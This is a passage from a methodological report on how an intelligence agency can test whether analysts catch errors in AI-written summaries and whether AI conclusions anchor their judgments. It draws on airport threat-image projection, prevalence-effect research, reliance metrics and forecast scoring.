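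| Two events merged | A fuel convoy reached the border on May 9. On May 11 a brigade practiced a river crossing at a distant training range. | On May 11 a brigade with a fuel convoy practiced a river crossing at the border. |
| Answer supplied where the sources are silent | The reports do not say whether a field hospital has deployed. | No field hospital has deployed. |

Each change is small but alters what an official would conclude. For example, cancelling leave during an exercise is routine, while cancelling it for the following two weeks is a warning sign. The claim about the brigades' return is much stronger if it comes from an intercepted call than from the ministry.

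Recent models do make factual slips of this kind. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists errors in AI summaries of research papers. Claude reported eight metrics where the paper had seven, and Qwen attached a made-up range of figures to one method. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) examined 103 summaries, largely using another language model as the judge, and found mostly subtle inaccuracies and unsupported inferences, including wrong dates and events in the wrong order. A good altered fact should therefore look like a plausible mix-up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs altered with figures from an earlier period or another company, or with transposed digits. In intelligence, the equivalent would be last month's vehicle count, or the count for the neighboring brigade.

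The most common type of planted error should be a dropped dissent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences to evaluate AI-written clinical notes. The omission rate was 3.45 percent, and the rate of invented content was 1.47 percent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that an omission can reverse a report's meaning even when every remaining statement is faithful to the report.

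Omissions seem to be hard for AI checkers as well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The study did not test people or count false alarms, but the result suggests that an agency should not expect a second AI to catch an omission like the quartermaster.

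A model can make a claim sound more certain by changing a verb. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), a forecast that the year's box-office takings "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a statement that they reached it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Chin-Yee that found that language models tend to exaggerate and overgeneralize when they summarize research. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists dropped qualifiers and merged claims among its ten types of summary error.

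Wrong attribution is a particular danger with intercepts. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in conversation summaries, includes swapped speakers and questions rewritten as statements. If a colonel asks whether the order to advance has arrived, and the summary says he reported that it had, an official could mistake a routine question for a sign that a war is starting.

Models also make up missing information. Nitzl and colleagues' tool did so on both of their trick questions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 15 cases in which GPT invented the content of redacted text, such as "headache" where the original was blank, and 11 more in which it invented follow-up appointments. Intelligence reports often contain redactions and garbled passages, so a summary tool has many chances to make this error.

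None of this shows how often an agency's own tool makes each kind of error. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and found only one open-source intelligence system whose rate of invented content anyone had measured from end to end. That rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions. An agency should log the genuine errors its reviewers catch and adjust the mix of planted errors to match, but plant more omissions than the log suggests, since reviewers probably catch few of those. It should also plant both errors that make a situation look calmer and errors that make it look more alarming, because reviewers may be better at catching errors that contradict what they expect.

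### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have tested their baggage screeners with planted threats for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar operators and industrial inspectors.

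The best evidence that these scores reflect how well screeners find real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analyzed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real items. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly half again as high for screeners who scored one standard deviation higher. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

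The scores became less useful as the average detection rate approached and then passed 90 percent, because most screeners were near the top of the scale and the test could no longer separate them well. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 projected images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10 percent of them each year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average nears 90 percent. An agency should do the same with its planted errors, and it has another reason to retire used ones, because analysts talk to each other.

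Airports can also show screeners a complete prepared image, with the bag and the threat already combined. Testers can inspect these images in advance and discard any that look wrong. They can also mix in prepared bags with no threat to measure false alarms, which Buser and colleagues could not do with threats projected onto passengers' own bags. In a 2005 study, Hofer and Schwaninger found scores from complete images reliable (above 0.7) and scores from projected threats unreliable (0.58 or lower). The two methods covered different kinds of baggage, though, and high scores on the projected threats may explain part of the gap.

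For an agency, the equivalent of a complete prepared image is an altered summary from a product that has already gone out, packaged with all its source reports. No official is waiting for it, so it is much safer than an altered live summary. But old material stands out in a queue of new reports. Last week's summaries from a neighboring desk would be a reasonable compromise, if the reviewer has not seen them and has clearance for the sources.

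### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

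*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift in the criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller than the average suggests.

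The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. All of these experiments used images, whereas a reviewer of summaries has to read and compare texts, so the percentages may not carry over. But the mechanism is plausible for reading too. After 300 sound summaries, a reviewer may take an odd phrase in the next one for awkward wording rather than an error.

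If the effect carries over, better models will make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose a tool makes a material error in 50 of every 1,000 summaries and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so 10 get through. A new version makes only five errors per 1,000, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, catches 60 percent, so two get through. Officials are better off with the new tool even though the reviewer has become worse. But the agency may keep quoting the old 80 percent and rely on it when it decides to use the tool for more sensitive work.

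Planting errors can counteract the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only a tenth of the displays contained a T. Scattering 50 extra displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding the targets in the ordinary displays, without noticeably increasing false alarms.

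However, when students had to look for both T and O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they improved only on that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often but did not inspect more of the display, which may explain the narrow benefit. An agency that planted only false dates might therefore train its reviewers to check dates, which would raise its detection rate without helping them catch omissions.

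Two other findings suggest caution about planting errors as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases to the workload did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. An agency that mainly wants to catch more errors should compare the cost of planting with that of a second reviewer.

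Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which probably taught people to expect nothing. Reviewers should therefore hear about each planted error soon after they decide, but they don't need confirmation of every summary they rightly approved.

### Choosing a planting rate

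A higher planting rate gives the agency more data and keeps reviewers more alert, but it also makes the test less like the job. If the tool makes a material error in one of every 200 summaries and testers alter one in 50, a reviewer who handles 800 summaries a month sees about 16 planted errors and four real ones. Her performance is then measured when errors are five times as common as they would otherwise be, which probably overstates how well she would do if the planting stopped.

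The agency should plant errors continuously at a low, steady rate instead of in a burst once a year. Airports project images of threats onto 1 to 4 percent of bags, and the airport in Buser and colleagues' study used 2.9 percent. Planting an error in one summary in 50, or 2 percent, would fall within that range. A rate of one in ten would produce results five times as fast, but reviewers would then spend much of their day correcting planted errors.

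Testers should also spread planted errors through the day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. If every planted error arrived early in the morning, the score would not show how reviewers perform in the last hour before a deadline.

### How many planted errors are enough

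A score based on a few planted errors can be far from the reviewer's true detection rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far. If a reviewer catches a share *q* of *n* planted errors, the 95 percent interval runs between the two values of

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is the constant 1.96. The table applies it to detection rates of about 70 percent.

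| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | 44% to 86% |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 128 | 90 | 62% to 78% |

The first row shows roughly what an agency can learn about one analyst in a month. An analyst who reviews 40 summaries a day for 20 working days sees 800, and if testers alter one in 50, she meets 16 planted errors. Catching 11 of them is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from one in seven to more than half. Even catching all 16 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 81 percent.

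Comparisons between analysts are just as unreliable. Suppose one analyst catches 80 percent of errors and another catches 60 percent. If each receives 16 planted errors a month, the weaker analyst would score at least as well as the stronger one in about one month out of seven.

The airport data lead to the same conclusion. Screeners needed an average of 125 projected threats each for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. They needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the person, and 481 for 0.9. At 16 planted errors a month, an analyst would need about eight months to reach 0.7, 13 months to reach 0.8 and two and a half years to reach 0.9. The formula that predicted the reliability of several raters' averaged scores also fits these figures. It implies that 16 planted errors would give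 a reliability of only about 0.23, so more than three-quarters of the variation in one month's scores would be noise. Analysts may differ from one another more than screeners do, in which case fewer planted errors would be enough, but an agency can't know that until it has its own data.

Pooling results across a desk solves much of the problem. Eight analysts meet 128 planted errors in a month, which gives the interval in the last row of the table. That interval is narrow enough for a manager to see whether the desk catches most errors or only about half, but 128 errors are too few to compare the six types of error, since each would have only about 21 cases. After three months each type would have 64 cases, and a detection rate of 70 percent would have an interval of about 58 to 80 percent.

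But a pooled figure can hide a serious problem. A desk that catches 70 percent of planted errors might consist of eight people who each catch 70 percent, or of seven who catch 80 percent and one who catches nothing. Extreme individual scores are worth following up even after one month. If an analyst catches none of 16 planted errors, her true rate is very probably below 20 percent. A manager should first find out whether she could open the reports and had time to read them.

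### Objections to planting

The most serious objection is that a planted error could contaminate live intelligence. Before the test ends, a reviewer might mention the false claim to a colleague or paste it into her notes. The workflow system might send a copy to another office. If the altered summary stays in the agency's searchable holdings, the AI tool could later retrieve it and summarize it as fact.

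Testers cannot count on later signers to stop an altered summary that escapes the test. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that was later overturned on appeal. The safeguards therefore have to be technical. Testers should alter only the summary, never a source report, and store it outside the holdings that the tool searches. The system should refuse to release or forward any test item, whatever the reviewer decides. Someone should check daily that the number of items withdrawn matches the number planted. Using test packages prepared from already released products reduces the risk further, because a false sentence about last week's exercise is less likely to end up in today's briefing.

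These measures make contamination unlikely but not impossible, since a person who has read a false claim may half remember it later. A desk that handles urgent warnings should not have planted errors in its live queue. Its reviewers can instead work through prepared packages in a separate session with a realistic deadline. They would know they were being tested, so the agency should assume their scores overstate how well they review live work.

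Planting errors could also damage analysts' trust in the agency. Analysts who discover that their managers have been feeding them false reports may feel trapped, and those who think the tool made a planted error may start to reject its correct work. Secrecy would make both problems worse, so the agency should announce the program, its purpose and the approximate planting rate before it begins. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that their airport monitored them in this way, and their scores still predicted the results of covert tests. Announcing the program may also help reviewers catch real errors, since Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit of planted targets mainly to people's belief that targets are more common. Promptly telling reviewers which errors were planted keeps them from blaming the tool. If they still become too suspicious, the agency can detect it from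 a rising false-alarm rate.

Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors without checking the sources. Baggage screeners have reported spotting some projected threats because the images looked artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured this effect by showing 600 images from an airport to 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lined up poorly with the other items in the bag, which made it easier to detect. But the paper estimated that removing this problem would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

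Alterations may be easier to detect in text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. They judged that 34 percent did not flow coherently from the surrounding sentences, though only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-generated. Before using an item, testers can give altered and unaltered summaries to people who don't have the sources and ask them to guess which is which. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the items need rewriting. Making harmless edits to the unaltered summaries also helps, because slightly rough wording is then no longer a sign of an error.

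Even a planted error that looks natural may be easier to catch than a real one. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79 percent of real items in covert tests and a larger share of projected threats. Scores on projected threats still distinguished better screeners from worse ones, so they were useful for comparing people or tracking a team over time. But an agency should treat its detection rate for planted errors as a probable upper limit on its rate for real ones.

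An agency can estimate the gap between the catch rates for planted and genuine errors by having a separate team fully recheck a random sample of reviewed summaries. Suppose reviewers corrected nine genuine material errors in a sample of 300 summaries, and the team finds six more. The reviewers caught nine of 15, or 60 percent. If they catch 80 percent of planted errors, the planted ones are probably too easy, although with only 15 genuine errors, the confidence interval around the 60 percent figure runs from about 36 to 80 percent. The true rate could also be lower than 60 percent, because the second team will have missed some errors too. At two hours per summary, the recheck would take 600 hours, so most agencies could do it only occasionally. It would also give the testers genuine errors to plant in later tests.

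## Comparing judgments made with and without the AI

An analyst can correct every planted error in a summary and still adopt its conclusion. Suppose the border summary puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent. She restores the quartermaster's report, fixes a date, and writes "20 percent" in the product because that number was already in the summary. She has checked the summary well, but nobody knows what she would have concluded from the reports alone.

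Testers can find out by comparing judgments that analysts make with the AI's conclusion in front of them and judgments they make without it. There are four main ways to do this:

| Design | What testers compare | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment | The analyst's view before and after she sees the summary | Reading time before the summary appears | Changes how she uses the summary |
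| Random withholding | Tasks with a summary and tasks without one | Slower work on some tasks | Needs many tasks and shows only averages |
| Blind second analyst | Two analysts' answers to the same question | A second full analysis | Analysts often disagree anyway |
| Differing summaries | Groups with the same sources but different AI conclusions | An exercise for dozens of analysts | Artificial, and gives no individual scores |

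### Anchoring

All four designs can detect anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or conclusion one sees. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number pulls later estimates toward it. The pull is stronger when the number comes first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On average, the distance between the estimate and the anchor was 51 percent of the distance between the true value and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68 percent when it came afterward.

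Analysts who start from an AI summary see the tool's estimate before forming their own, and it can anchor their judgment even if they don't trust the tool. An analyst who thinks the tool is mediocre might raise its estimate of 20 percent to 30 and feel that she has been skeptical, when the reports alone would have led her to 50.

### Recording a first judgment

In the first-judgment design, the analyst reads the reports and records a likelihood, a confidence level and the two or three reports that matter most. The system locks this entry before showing her the AI's summary, and she then records a final judgment. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and the West Point experiment used a version of it.

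*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which people state their confidence both before and after receiving advice. The second rating is worth collecting because advice can raise confidence more than it raises accuracy. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answers and stated confidence went from 62.4 to 69.9 percent correct, while their own confidence rose about twice as much, from 68.5 to 84.5 percent.

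The main drawback is the time required. Reading all 30 border reports takes two hours, so an agency would have time to collect first judgments on only a sample of tasks. It could instead give the analyst 20 minutes to read whichever reports she chooses, but her first judgment would then be weaker, and she would have good reason to change it. Some analysts may also protect themselves by entering 50 percent every time. Testers can spot this by checking whether an analyst's first judgments vary from case to case.

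Recording a first judgment also changes the behavior it is supposed to measure. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One group had no help and scored 33 percent. A second group could consult ChatGPT from the start and scored 49 percent. A third group could answer alone before ChatGPT became available. This group scored 38 percent alone and 67 percent after consulting ChatGPT, and used about twice as many prompts as the second group.

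ChatGPT's answers were always correct in this study, so the results show that answering first helped people use good advice, but not whether it helped them resist bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people who have already worked on a problem may follow wrong advice less often, but may also become attached to their own first answer and ignore good advice. Analysts may therefore behave differently on first-judgment tasks than when they see the summary first. An agency can estimate the difference by asking for first judgments on a random sample of tasks and comparing the finished products with those from other tasks.

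### Whether the analyst can tell good advice from bad

Schemmer and colleagues define two measures that use the person's first judgment. Both count only cases in which that judgment differed from the AI's answer and one of the two was right.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person adopted its answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

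Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept her answer / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose an analyst and the AI disagree in 100 such cases. In 60, her initial answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 45 of these, so her RAIR is 75 percent. In the other 40, her initial answer is right and the AI's is wrong. She keeps her answer in 12 of these, so her RSR is 30 percent.

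The analyst accepts the AI's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong, so she is not discriminating between good and bad advice. She moved to its answer in 75 percent of the cases where it was right and in 28 of the 40 cases where it was wrong, or 70 percent. The first figure alone would look like a healthy openness to good advice. An analyst who could discriminate might accept 75 percent of the right answers and reject 75 percent of the wrong ones, adopting only 10 of the 40 wrong answers.

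Her accuracy still improves. She corrects 45 wrong answers and gives up 28 right ones, for a net gain of 17. But had she simply copied the AI in all 100 cases, she would have gained 60 and lost 40, for a net gain of 20. Schemmer and colleagues express this as a condition. If nothing changes in the cases where the two agreed, the person and the AI together beat the AI alone only when

RSR × (cases where only the AI was wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the person was wrong)

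In this example, the left side is 12 and the right side is 15. The AI made her more accurate, but her review made the AI's answers slightly less accurate. An agency that looked only at her improvement would miss that loss.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RAIR of 29.6 percent and an RSR of 71.9 percent. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. However, an RSR of 71.9 percent means that participants switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice was. (The task was very hard, and people working alone were right only about 55 percent of the time.)

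A change to the tool can improve one measure while making the other worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased RAIR but reduced RSR, so an agency that tracked only RAIR would have called the examples an improvement. Even a better combined score may not mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance overall, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

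These measures require a known right answer, so testers should use questions that the reports settle, such as how many independent sources support the exercise explanation or whether any report conflicts with it. The measures also require many cases. If the analyst and the AI disagree on one question in five, testers need 500 first judgments to get 100 disagreements. Even then, the gap between her 75 and 70 percent has a 95 percent interval from about −13 to +23 percentage points, so she might still discriminate a little. Most agencies would have to pool results across a desk.

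### How far an estimate moves

When judgments are probabilities, testers can measure how far the analyst moved toward the AI's figure without knowing who was right. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Weight of advice measures how far an analyst moves from her first estimate toward the AI's, from 0 if she ignores the advice to 1 if she adopts it. If she first says 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 percent and settles on 70 percent, she has moved 30 of a possible 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.75.

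The reliance score in the pathology experiment is similar but does not record whether the analyst moved toward or away from the advice. If she drops from 40 to 30 percent after seeing the AI's 80 percent, her weight of advice is −0.25, but her reliance score is about 0.17, as if she had moved slightly toward the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues also describe flaws in the weight of advice. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It can exceed 1, and researchers often clip such values, which can hide extreme reactions. It is also erratic when the first estimate is very close to the advice. For example, someone who goes from 50 to 60 percent after advice of 52 percent scores 5.

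One way to avoid these problems is to analyze all the cases together. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that treated each final estimate as a mix of the specialist's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The specialist's estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Specialists tended to move toward the AI's estimate whether its advice would have improved their own or made it worse.

A high weight of advice is not necessarily a fault. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark of about 0.5 for rational use of well-intentioned, independent advice, though people typically move only about 30 percent of the way. But 0.5 is the right weight only if the two estimates are equally good. If their errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best weight for the advice is

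(typical error of the first estimate)² / [(typical error of the first estimate)² + (typical error of the advice)²]

If the analyst is typically off by 20 points and the AI by 10, this gives 400 / 500, or 0.8. A weight of 0.75 would be sensible for an analyst who has skimmed five reports and then sees a sound summary of all 30. The same weight would be alarming if she had read everything and the summary had left out the quartermaster. Testers should therefore compare an analyst's average weight on faithful summaries with her average on faulty ones, because if both are 0.75, she is treating the two alike.

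### Withholding the summary at random

Instead of asking analysts for first judgments, an agency can have the system randomly select some requests as they arrive and give the analyst only the reports, without the AI summary. Testers then compare the products made with and without the summary for material errors, completeness, stated likelihoods and time taken.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a framework for this type of test. A person makes the final decision in every case, so an agency can use the design even where rules forbid leaving decisions to an AI. The agency has to choose at random which tasks come with the AI summary, because managers would probably withhold it on easy or unimportant ones, which would make unaided work look better than it is. Scorers should not know which products were written with a summary.

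*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 2,004 people. Participants saw mock search results on a disputed health topic, with either no AI summary or one that stressed benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the direction they stressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries at the top of the page had a larger effect than those in the middle. The participants were members of the public with no product to sign, so the size of the effect is little guide to how analysts would respond. But the control group allowed the researchers to detect the effect without a record of participants' initial opinions.

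This design measures the tool's effect on a desk's work as a whole, but cannot show whether a particular analyst was swayed on a particular day. It also needs many tasks. Suppose 20 percent of products contain a material error without the summary and 10 percent with it. If an agency withholds the summary on one task in ten, it needs about 1,330 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A desk that completes 16 assessments a week would take about 19 months. Withholding the summary on half of all tasks would shorten this to about six months, but would slow half the desk's work. Urgent warnings should be exempt, so the results will not apply to them.

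Unaided work also becomes a less reliable baseline after analysts have used the tool for a while. An analyst who has used summaries for a year may be out of practice at reading 30 reports, so the tool may look more helpful than it would have when she started. She may also remember yesterday's summary on the same brigades, or paste the reports into another AI tool. An agency should therefore collect some unaided work before it introduces the tool.

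### A blind second analyst

For a sample of tasks, a second analyst can answer the same question from the same reports without seeing the AI summary or the first analyst's draft. The first analyst doesn't need to know which tasks are in the sample, so the test does not change her behavior.

This comparison requires a complete second analysis. In the German experiment, experienced analysts each took nearly four hours to work through 50 news articles. The second analyst also has to know the subject, and small desks may have nobody to spare.

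Disagreement between the two analysts is hard to interpret because experts often disagree without any AI. The pathology researchers chose their task partly because specialists are known to disagree widely on it. An agency therefore needs a baseline from pairs in which neither analyst had a summary. If such pairs differ by 15 points on average, a 15-point difference between an assisted and an unassisted analyst is no evidence that the tool influenced the judgment.

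The direction of the differences is more useful than their size. Suppose that on a set of questions the AI's average estimate is 80 percent, the blind analysts average 55 and the assisted analysts average 72. The assisted average is 17 points closer to the AI's out of a possible 25, so the group's weight of advice is roughly 0.68. The blind analysts' estimates stand in for the first judgments that the assisted analysts never made. Schemmer and colleagues propose a similar substitute, a model built from people's unaided answers that would predict what someone would have said without advice. Both methods give an approximation, because the substitute estimate may differ from the one the person being tested would have made.

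Blind duplicates can also help show whether analysts agree because they read the same AI summary. If two analysts who read the summary agree much more often than two who didn't, the summary is probably producing some of the agreement. A manager who sees three offices agree might count three independent judgments when all three offices started from the same AI draft.

### Same sources, different conclusions

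The fourth design directly tests whether the AI's conclusion affects the assessment. Testers choose a closed case with mixed evidence and prepare two summaries that point to different conclusions. They pair analysts with similar experience and subject knowledge, then randomly give each member of a pair a different summary. Everyone gets the same sources, question and deadline.

Suppose two groups of analysts receive identical sources, but one group's summary puts the likelihood of an attack at 70 percent and the other's puts it at 30 percent. The groups' mean assessments are 64 percent and 38 percent, respectively. The summaries differ by 40 percentage points and the mean assessments by 26, so 26 / 40, or 65 percent, of the difference between the summaries appeared in the analysts' judgments. If the analysts had relied on the sources alone, the two means would have differed only by chance.

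With 20 analysts in each group and a spread (standard deviation) of 15 points within each, the 95 percent interval for the share that passed through runs from about 41 to 89 percent, which is imprecise but clearly above zero. Very different behavior can also produce the same average. Every analyst might have moved about two-thirds of the way toward the summary, or 13 in each group might have copied its figure while seven ignored it. Testers should look at the individual estimates before deciding how to respond.

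Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, ran a closely parallel experiment with 278 Americans and four Amazon products. They made positive and negative versions of each of Amazon's real AI summaries of customer reviews by reversing its judgments, for example changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up". Participants saw a summary and four customer reviews, which sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted, and rated the product after each step. The summary moved attitudes by an estimated 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by 0.39 points when it came after them.

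When the reviews contradicted the summary, participants moved more toward the reviews, even if they had seen the summary first. This is encouraging for analysts who read their sources, but the survey put only four short reviews on the screen, while an analyst with 30 reports has to decide to open them. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking analysts whether a summary swayed them would not replace the exercise.

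Both versions of the summary should contain the same true statements and differ in order, emphasis and the final estimate. If an agency instead reversed each claim, as Wang and colleagues did, analysts who compared the summary with its sources would find false statements, and the exercise would become another planted-error test. Testers may be able to get realistic versions by running the tool several times on the same reports, since *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a model can alter, omit or add information when it carries out a task.

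If analysts don't have time to read everything, some of the gap will reasonably pass through, because a normally reliable tool deserves some weight. Running the exercise with both a short and a generous deadline would show whether the share falls when they have time. A half-day exercise for 40 analysts takes 20 working days of their time, plus preparation. Testers must tell the analysts afterward that the conclusions were assigned for the test, and keep both summaries out of the agency's holdings.

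### When the AI has chosen the reports

An analyst's first judgment is not independent of the AI if the AI selected the reports she read. For example, the search software might rank the 30 border reports and show her the top ten, all press items and satellite images. She reads all ten, records an 85 percent chance that the deployment is an exercise, and then sees a summary that gives the same figure. Her weight of advice is undefined because her first estimate equals the AI's. The record would appear to show two independent readings of the evidence that agree, although both omitted the quartermaster report.

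Other designs can fail in the same way. A blind second analyst who receives the same ten reports will probably reach the same conclusion. Random withholding will not detect the problem if the system removes the summary but keeps the ranking. The differing-summaries exercise cannot detect it, because everyone receives the same sources by design.

The agency therefore has to withhold the AI's selection of reports as well as its summary on some tasks. An analyst working without the AI could search the holdings herself or read the reports in random order. Testers could then compare the analysts' conclusions and which reports each analyst considered important. This takes much longer, and no analyst can read everything an agency holds. Older search software and human collectors also determine what analysts see, so the comparison can only show what the AI's selection adds or leaves out.

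### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The four designs measure how much the AI influenced a judgment, but not whether it made the judgment more accurate. To measure accuracy, an agency has to keep the forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. The standard measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability (as a fraction) and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

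| Forecast of an attack | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first judgment, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| AI's estimate, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Analyst's final judgment, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

One case proves very little, since an event with a 40 percent chance happens fairly often. Averages over many cases show whether the final judgments beat the first judgments and the AI alone. They also help show whether a weight of advice of 0.75 was too high. If the AI's forecasts are much better than the analysts' first judgments, the analysts should probably have moved further toward them.

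Analysts could have recorded and scored probabilities long before language models existed, so The Cipher Brief's article on replacing the intelligence cycle exaggerates when it claims that AI will make analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". AI tools may make the records easier to keep, but analysts still have to wait for outcomes before they can score their judgments.

Suppose final judgments are better than first judgments by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.15. An agency would need about 440 resolved forecasts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. An analyst who makes two forecasts a week would take more than four years to make that many. A desk of eight such analysts would take about six months, plus the time until the last outcomes are known. It would take longer if many of the forecasts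 concern the same crisis and so tend to be right or wrong together, and the agency may replace the model before it has enough results.

Using old cases would avoid the wait for outcomes, but analysts may remember what happened. The model may also have learned the outcome from its training data, which would make its forecasts look far better than on a live question.

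## What review times and activity logs can show

An agency needs hundreds of cases, and often months, to learn whether its forecasts are improving or its reviewers are catching planted errors. Its workflow software can record details of every review immediately and at almost no cost, such as when a reviewer opened a summary, which reports she clicked on, what she changed and when she approved it. But these logs don't measure how carefully she thought about the summary.

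### Whether there is time to review at all

An agency can check whether its reviewers have enough hours before it looks at any logs. Suppose a desk receives 120 summaries a shift and each takes seven minutes to review: three to read the summary and four to check two of its sources. The desk needs 14 hours of review time, but its two reviewers each have six usable hours after meetings, breaks and handovers, for a total of 12. They could finish 102 reviews and would have no time for the other 18, so sign-off on that desk cannot be substantive for every summary.

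A desk with enough review hours over a whole shift can still run short at the busiest time. If 40 of the 120 summaries arrive in the last hour before a deadline, they need four hours and 40 minutes of review, but two people have only two hours between them. The agency should repeat the calculation for each hour of the shift. It should also time some careful reviews, because a manager's guess at how long a review takes is likely to be too low.

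The result depends on what the agency counts as a review. Seven minutes is enough to catch a false citation but not to find a report that the summary left out. If every review took two hours, as a full reading of the border reports does, the two reviewers could cover only six summaries a shift. A desk that passes the calculation at seven minutes per review has shown only that its reviewers have time to check two sources per summary, not that they check them.

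### What each signal can show

Six signals are easy to collect from ordinary workflow software:

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time before approval, compared with length | The reviewer approved the text too quickly to have read it in that window | Whether a slow reviewer was reading or on the phone |
| Sources opened | Whether she looked at any report the summary did not cite | Whether she read or understood what she opened |
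| Edits by type | Whether she changed judgments, caveats and confidence levels, or only wording | Whether a summary she left alone was correct |
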